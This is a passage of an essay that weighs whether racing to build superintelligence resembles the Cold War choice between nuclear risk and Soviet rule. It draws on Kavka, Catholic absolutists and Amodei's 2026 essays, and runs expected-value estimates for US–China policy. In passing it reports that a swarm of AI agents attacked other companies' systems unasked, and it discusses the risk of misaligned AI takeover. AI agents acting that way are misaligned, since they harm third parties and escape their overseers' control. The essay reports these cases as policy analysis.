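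Kavka meant the rule for disasters of roughly similar size. Without that condition, following it would mean accepting a 9% chance of death to avoid a 10% chance of a broken leg. In the earlier example of racing and yielding, the total chance of extinction or an atrocity ruler is 37% for racing and 55% for yielding, so Kavka's rule favours racing. The rule is sensible for officials who suspect that both outcomes would waste most of humanity's potential, but not for someone who thinks extinction would mean the loss of 10²⁴ lives and the tyranny would last a century.

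The rule also requires people to agree on which disaster is more likely. Russell thought war was almost certain if the policy of instant retaliation continued, so under Kavka's rule he would have had to choose disarmament.

In his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. A government might prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's cities, even though retaliating would kill millions of people for nothing. If retaliation would be wrong, the intention looks evil, but it may prevent a terrible crime "without actually harming anyone". A good and rational leader might be unable to form this intention, knowing they would have no reason to carry it out, and so might have to make themselves worse to protect people.

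### An absolute rule that favoured yielding

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, three Catholic philosophers, rejected that conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). As Bishop (1988), in *The Crime of Deterrence*, explains, they were absolutists. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may intentionally kill innocent people.
2. Someone who has sincerely decided to kill innocent people if a certain thing happens already has a wrongful intention, even if it never happens.
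3. Western governments threatened to destroy Soviet cities. They couldn't all be bluffing, because the threat relied on large numbers of people who were ready to carry it out.
4. Western governments therefore had to give up the deterrent, even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

They knew that giving up the deterrent might be dangerous. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* quotes them on "the menace of Soviet power if it were undeterred". Grisez, in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, repeats his 1970 conclusion that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify keeping the deterrent. A critical review in Crisis Magazine called the book "the Catholic case for surrender".

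People who refused to weigh consequences accepted that a government with a record of mass murder might dominate them. The prohibition on empowering mass murderers seems to forbid accepting that risk. Someone might understandably feel bound by both rules. The three philosophers, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, hold that common morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets" but also rules out the intent to kill innocents.

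They resolved the conflict by distinguishing duties to do something from duties not to do something. People can oppose a tyranny in many ways, and the duty to oppose it requires only permissible ones. The rule against killing innocents forbids particular acts, and people can always obey it by not doing them. They thought the duty to oppose the Soviet Union yielded when the only effective way to do so was to threaten its cities.

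Rules that only forbid actions rarely conflict, because someone can usually keep them all by not acting, but conflict is much more likely when a rule also covers failures to act. If the prohibition on empowering mass murderers forbids only active help, the West could have kept both rules by disarming and then refusing to cooperate with its conquerors. On most accounts, disarming would have been allowing harm rather than doing it, because the West would have been withdrawing protection that it provided itself. But if the prohibition also forbids letting a murderer win, the West would have broken one rule by keeping its nuclear weapons and the other by giving them up, unless it could have defended itself without them.

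A defender who wants the prohibition to forbid slowing down in an arms race can't easily also treat it as absolute. An absolute rule against letting murderers win could require people to threaten, or even kill, any number of innocents to stop them. Anscombe would have rejected that, and so would most of the philosophers whose arguments support the prohibition.

The West would still have faced moral difficulties after disarming. Hook pointed out in the debate with Russell that without nuclear weapons to deter them, the Russians could demand that the West hand over anyone they wanted, including him. An absolutist could refuse because handing over an innocent person is a forbidden act, but would again have to accept whatever the Soviet government did in response, now with much less protection.

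The deterrent also endangered people who had no part in the conflict. Russell argued that whatever right a country has to preserve its own form of government, it has no right to kill millions of people in India and Africa who "wish only to be let alone". Many of the Soviet citizens the West threatened were victims of the government it was trying to deter.

This objection applies directly to officials who race to build superintelligence, since they would be risking the lives of people in every other country. The argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez applies less well, because those officials don't intend to kill anyone. To condemn racing, an absolutist needs a rule against imposing grave risks on innocent people, which is much harder to make absolute than a rule against intentional killing.

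### After the Soviet collapse

The West neither surrendered nor fought a nuclear war. It kept its weapons, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Hook turned out to be right that there were other possibilities, and the policy he favoured had a much better result than Russell feared.

Russell was right that Soviet rule would not last forever; it ended after 74 years. The terror eased after Stalin died, and in the 1980s the Communist Party's leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began the reforms that led to the Soviet collapse. This is strong evidence against the idea that a totalitarian government can never change from within.

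Soviet history is much weaker evidence about a government that rules the whole world than about one with foreign rivals. Soviet citizens could listen to foreign radio stations, and their leaders could see that Western countries were richer. The leaders also spent a large part of the country's income on competing with Western armies. Hook and Jaspers worried about a world government that would face none of these pressures. Communist parties still govern China and North Korea, even though both countries have rivals abroad.

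It's harder still to learn from the absence of a nuclear war. There were some alarming incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain had ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down, though other Soviet veterans have doubted his account. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told journalists years later that he had reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

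Incidents like these are hard to turn into a probability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argues that accidents don't cause war, because someone still has to decide to fight. Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as real. Lackey adds that the danger fell after the 1960s, when both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike and therefore less reason to fire quickly. Russell had not considered this in his 1959 book on nuclear war.

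Thirty years without nuclear war count against Russell's prediction. If we read "almost a certainty" as a 90% chance of nuclear war between 1961 and 1991, the risk was about 7.4% a year. Someone who in 1961 thought this estimate and a risk of 1% a year equally likely to be right should by 1991 have given Russell's only about a 12% chance.

But peace hardly helps to distinguish between lower risks. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for those thirty years was 74% if the risk was 1% a year, and 97% if it was 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should still give the 1% risk a probability of about 43%. So the peace is quite compatible with a policy that had about a one in four chance of ending in nuclear war.

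The absence of a war may be even weaker evidence about the risk of one that would have killed everyone. Survivors of a war that killed hundreds of millions could have counted it against the policy, but extinction would have left nobody to do so. Some philosophers conclude that survival tells people nothing about the risk of extinction, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. Others think survival is evidence like any other, but even then it is compatible with a risk that most people would find appalling.

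## Whether the AI race poses this choice

Officials deciding how fast to build AI may not have to choose between extinction and a murderous ruler, just as nobody ended up having to choose between Soviet rule and nuclear war. Many people who want to stay ahead of China think they face something close to that choice. They rely on three claims: China would win if other countries slowed down, the winner would rule the world, and China's leaders would then rule as they do now.

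### The argument for staying ahead

The best-known version is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. He imagines AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government that owned such systems could build swarms of armed drones, read everyone's messages, tailor propaganda to each person and plan its strategy better than any human adviser. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and most people are only willing to be so cruel. AI systems might have no such limit. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

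Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the most serious threat, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI to watch and repress Uyghurs. He puts democracies that compete in AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries and AI companies. He objects to the CCP because it could build a tyranny nobody could escape. That argument is about outcomes and would apply even if the CCP's leaders had never killed anyone, so it doesn't rely on the prohibition.

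He thought authoritarian countries would keep building AI whatever democracies did, and called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wanted to deny China advanced chips and chip-making machines for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic countries limit the pace of progress together, and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he kept a condition about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it as allowing companies in democracies to slow down only by the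 length of their lead over projects associated with the CCP. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about chips but doubts that such an adversarial approach to China will lead to a good outcome. He also complains that Amodei's January essay commits Anthropic to racing and doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later.

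Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher with whom Mowshowitz broadly agrees, thinks the danger from the AI systems themselves is much greater than Amodei implies. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%, and at perhaps 20% even if Anthropic led the field by three months. He also thinks that Amodei encourages authoritarian countries to race harder by talking about overpowering them instead of offering them a deal. Oliver Habryka's view of dictators' values would strengthen this criticism, because if a future under Xi Jinping would be fairly good, there is less reason to risk extinction to prevent it.

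### Whether China would win if others slowed down

The American lead is large in computing power and small in the AI models themselves, according to Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*. The paper estimated that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*. But Chinese laboratories stay close behind, partly by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

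That lead may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety would greatly reduce the risk, and Greenblatt thinks a substantial reduction would take a lead of two or three years. The shortfall is therefore between zero (a one-year slowdown with a one-year lead) and two and a half years (a three-year slowdown with a six-month lead). If the race poses a dilemma at all, it is whether to slow down for that additional time.

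Slower progress on the best American models might also slow China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect American models against theft and "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to copying, they would have less to copy. If Chinese spies can steal the best American models, the United States has no real lead to protect, and racing only gives both countries more dangerous systems sooner. Chinese researchers could still improve on what they had, so the United States could still lose its lead, but the danger would be smaller.

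A country with far more computing power could also use as much of it as its rival does to make AI more capable and put the rest into safety research. Greenblatt likes this idea but warns that it may not gain much time. Once AI systems do most of the research, progress could be so fast that even a fifth or a tenth of the computing power would sustain a dangerous pace.

Other critics think Amodei already concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who rejected the plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It is unclear from this slogan what the winner would gain.

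### Whether the winner would rule the world

Amodei worries that even nuclear weapons might not stop a country with a decisive lead in AI. Its AI systems might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. The country might also take over others through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there would never be a clear moment to retaliate.

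Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. A better AI model doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody still has to obtain minerals, build factories, generate power and train engineers. One country might have the best model while another uses AI in more of its factories, and a lead in September might disappear in October. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong post, similarly calls the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" (power that nobody else can counter) "tremendously underexamined".

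Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the risk of losing control, and to dominate democracies militarily if they keep it. But if the CCP loses control of its own superintelligence, the result is an AI takeover and not rule by the CCP, so the more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the less likely they should think it is that anyone will use AI to rule the world.

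The AI race could start a war before anyone wins it. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if the Chinese government thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before their lead became permanent.

The world might also end up divided. Amodei imagines several powers, each with AI strong enough to crush dissent at home but not to conquer the others. One commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome* worries that the parts of space under Chinese control would then be illiberal, and that an AI surveillance state might lock in something like the CCP's current ideology. That would be terrible for the people living there, but very different from one ruler controlling everything. Suppose the CCP controlled a fifth of the future and free societies controlled the rest. If an entirely free future is worth 1, extinction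 0, and a future entirely under CCP rule v, the divided future is worth 0.8 + 0.2v. It would still be worth 0.8 if life under the CCP were worth nothing, and would be worse than extinction only if v were below −4.

### How China's leaders would rule

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one or a few party leaders would probably keep immense power. It also argues that the best possible future may look strange by today's standards, and that liberal societies are better at taking strange ideas seriously. The post notes that Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, so the problem seems to be China's system of government rather than "Chinese values".

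*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* challenges that preference. Its author sees no obvious reason to cheer for either government, and thinks China's governing class is much more intelligent than America's. One reply is that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions, as happened with the origins of Covid-19. The United States also has more checks and balances. I find this reply persuasive. It applies to the risk of extinction as well as tyranny, because other countries can't learn from an accident they never hear about.

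A government's repression at home is weaker evidence of what it would do abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the CCP's use of AI. Mowshowitz presumes that the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also expects AI to undermine democracy everywhere, because governments will no longer need large numbers of people to work, fight or carry out orders. If so, American institutions will protect people less after the race than they do now.

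The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure. So a democratic government may punish a company for refusing to help with surveillance, but employees of its competitors can still protest publicly, which would be much more dangerous in China.

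Chinese control looks worse to me on average, mainly because fewer people could challenge a mistake or a crime. That is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it doesn't show that a Chinese victory would produce a ruler who commits atrocities. The evidence doesn't settle whether Xi is a mass murderer, and nobody knows who will lead either country when superintelligence arrives.

### Putting estimates into the formula

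The break-even value of v in the earlier examples was 1 − E/A, where E is how much slowing down lowers the chance of extinction and A is how much it raises the chance of an atrocity ruler. For AI, A depends on two of the claims above. If slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese victory by w, and the winner has a chance r of ruling the world, then A = w × r. The remaining claim, about how China's leaders would rule, determines v.

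Published estimates of the danger vary widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. Greenblatt's 40% refers to AI takeovers, some of which might leave many people alive, but I treat them here as no better than extinction.

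Suppose that slowing down for longer than the American lead would halve the danger, and that w is 30 percentage points, counting only victories in which China keeps control of its AI. Both figures are guesses, and so are the values of r in the table. The published estimates are also only opinions, though better-informed ones. Slowing down has the higher expected value if v is above the number shown:

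| Estimated danger if the US races | Winner has a 10% chance of ruling the world | 50% chance | Certain to rule the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median researcher) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10% (Ord) | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 40% (Greenblatt) | −5.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Someone who thinks v is 0.5 would race in four of the nine cases and slow down in the other five. The disagreement about whether a winner would rule the world matters about as much as the disagreement about extinction. On Ord's estimate, lowering r from 100% to 10% turns a strong case for racing into a case for slowing down, even if Chinese rule would be somewhat worse than extinction.

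Several other changes can reverse the result:

- If China would take the lead and be just as reckless, slowing down wouldn't reduce the danger at all. E would be 0 and the break-even point would be 1, so racing would be better for any v below 1. Amodei's view of Chinese projects comes close to this.
- If China slowed down too, w would be 0. Slowing down would then be better whatever v was, as long as it reduced the danger.
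- If a future without an atrocity ruler would be worth only 0.8 on average, because Americans might also misuse superintelligence, every number in the table would move a fifth of the way towards 0. On Ord's estimate with a 50% chance of world rule, the break-even point would fall from 0.67 to 0.53, so someone who thinks v is 0.6 would switch from racing to slowing down.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs, so officials can't use the formula to decide what to do. The formula still shows that persuading China to slow down would be worth more than almost any improvement in our estimate of v.

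### Ways to avoid the choice

**A joint slowdown.** Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the aim of their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

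Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried about a similar problem between countries. He thought that if the United States and China were about even in AI, it would make sense for both to keep advancing it.

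Whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose each country values winning at 1, losing at 0.3, sharing control at 0.8 and extinction at 0. If both keep an agreement to slow down, the risk of extinction is 10%, so each can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If one country races while the other slows down and the risk is 20%, the racing country can expect 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it has a reason to cheat. If the risk is 30%, it can expect only 0.7, so it would rather keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other country to do the same.

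Chinese leaders' beliefs therefore matter. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. We can't infer from one essay what Xi would give up for an agreement, but leaders who believe the warning would have a selfish reason to want one.

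The United States and China have begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After their November meeting in Shenzhen, China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. These steps are useful, but they don't limit how fast either country builds AI.

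Amodei's own plan makes an agreement harder in one respect, because it asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese government's hostile response. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November Amodei again wanted to combine rules for American companies with chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

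An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. In January Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce one. Greenblatt thinks the best agreements would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties, but that enforcement would still be possible. The simplest option might be for each country to destroy a large fraction of its AI chips, which would slow both down without anyone inspecting every experiment. He doubts that governments currently have the political will for this.

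Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban by the United States alone would worsen the dilemma, because it would amount to a very long slowdown by one side. A worldwide ban would prevent both extinction by superintelligence and rule by whoever controlled it for as long as governments enforced the ban, but they would have to keep checking compliance for decades as chips and methods improved. Amodei also objects that a ban would give up AI's benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

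Rivals might agree in advance to divide the benefits of superintelligence, so that none of them has to win the race to get a decent future. This would reduce the pressure to race, but it could also guarantee a murderous government a permanent share of the world. Whether that breaks the prohibition depends on what the government gains. If it only keeps the territory it already rules, the agreement gives it no new subjects. But it might become much harder to overthrow, so a defender of the prohibition should also demand limits on the government's use of AI against its own people. Amodei wants an international taboo against such uses, and would treat some AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity.

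Governments could also try to prevent any small group from using AI to seize power. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let single individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. His November proposals would let regulators block dangerous training, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor.

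It is unclear whether such limits would hold. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch. Many competing AI systems might also fail to keep one another in check. Amodei notes that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems might all fail together, and Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would be much better than humans at cooperating with one another.

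American companies are currently trying the more modest approach of slowing down without losing the lead. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is still racing towards superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race.

### What the prohibition would forbid

The prohibition doesn't forbid slowing down to make AI safer, but it is relevant to other decisions that governments, companies and engineers already face. It applies to each of those decisions only if the people who would gain power count as mass murderers.

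Selling advanced chips is the clearest violation. Amodei compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether the CCP catches up. Since Huawei can supply little computing power, a seller can't easily claim that China would get the same chips elsewhere. Some people defend sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, but Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway. Even if he is wrong, their defence appeals to consequences, so someone who treats the prohibition as absolute wouldn't accept it.

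Sharing safety research is much harder to judge. Suppose the rival is going to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and the research would raise the chance that the rival keeps control of it from 70% to 90%. Sharing the research then moves 20 percentage points of probability from extinction to rule by murderers, which is almost exactly the choice between "red" and dead that the Cold War never quite posed. E and A are equal, so the break-even point is 0, and expected value favours sharing whenever life under the ruler would be better than no life at all.

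How people share the research also matters. Researchers who publish a method for keeping AI under control give it to everyone, and their plan doesn't require the rival to win. Officials who secretly send it to a murderous government so that its laboratory will finish first are helping that government take over the world. I think the prohibition should allow the publication and forbid the secret transfer, even though both might lower the risk of extinction by the same amount. A defender of the prohibition still has to accept that the published method may let the murderers keep control of their system.

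A treaty to slow AI development together doesn't empower either side if it leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Governments often have to negotiate with people they consider murderers, and a treaty that lowers the risk of extinction without giving the rival chips, territory or a permanent share of power clearly complies with the prohibition. That might not hold if the rival demanded any of these in return.

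Engineers at an American company also have to consider their own government. Scott Alexander tentatively cleared people who work with AI companies in *What Deontological Bars?*, but he was thinking mostly about the risk that the companies' products get out of control. An engineer might instead worry that a future president will use the company's AI for mass surveillance or to kill people. The prohibition doesn't require the engineer to resign today, because the mere possibility that unknown people will commit crimes doesn't make someone a knowing helper of mass murderers. That could change if the government ordered or clearly planned mass killing and the engineer kept improving the systems it would use.

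By then it might be too late to take back what the engineer had built. A rule against helping known murderers gives little protection when the help is permanent and nobody knows who will end up using the system. Engineers who share the prohibition's aim therefore have a reason to insist on limits before they build it, including the right to refuse particular uses, even if they trust the people now in power.
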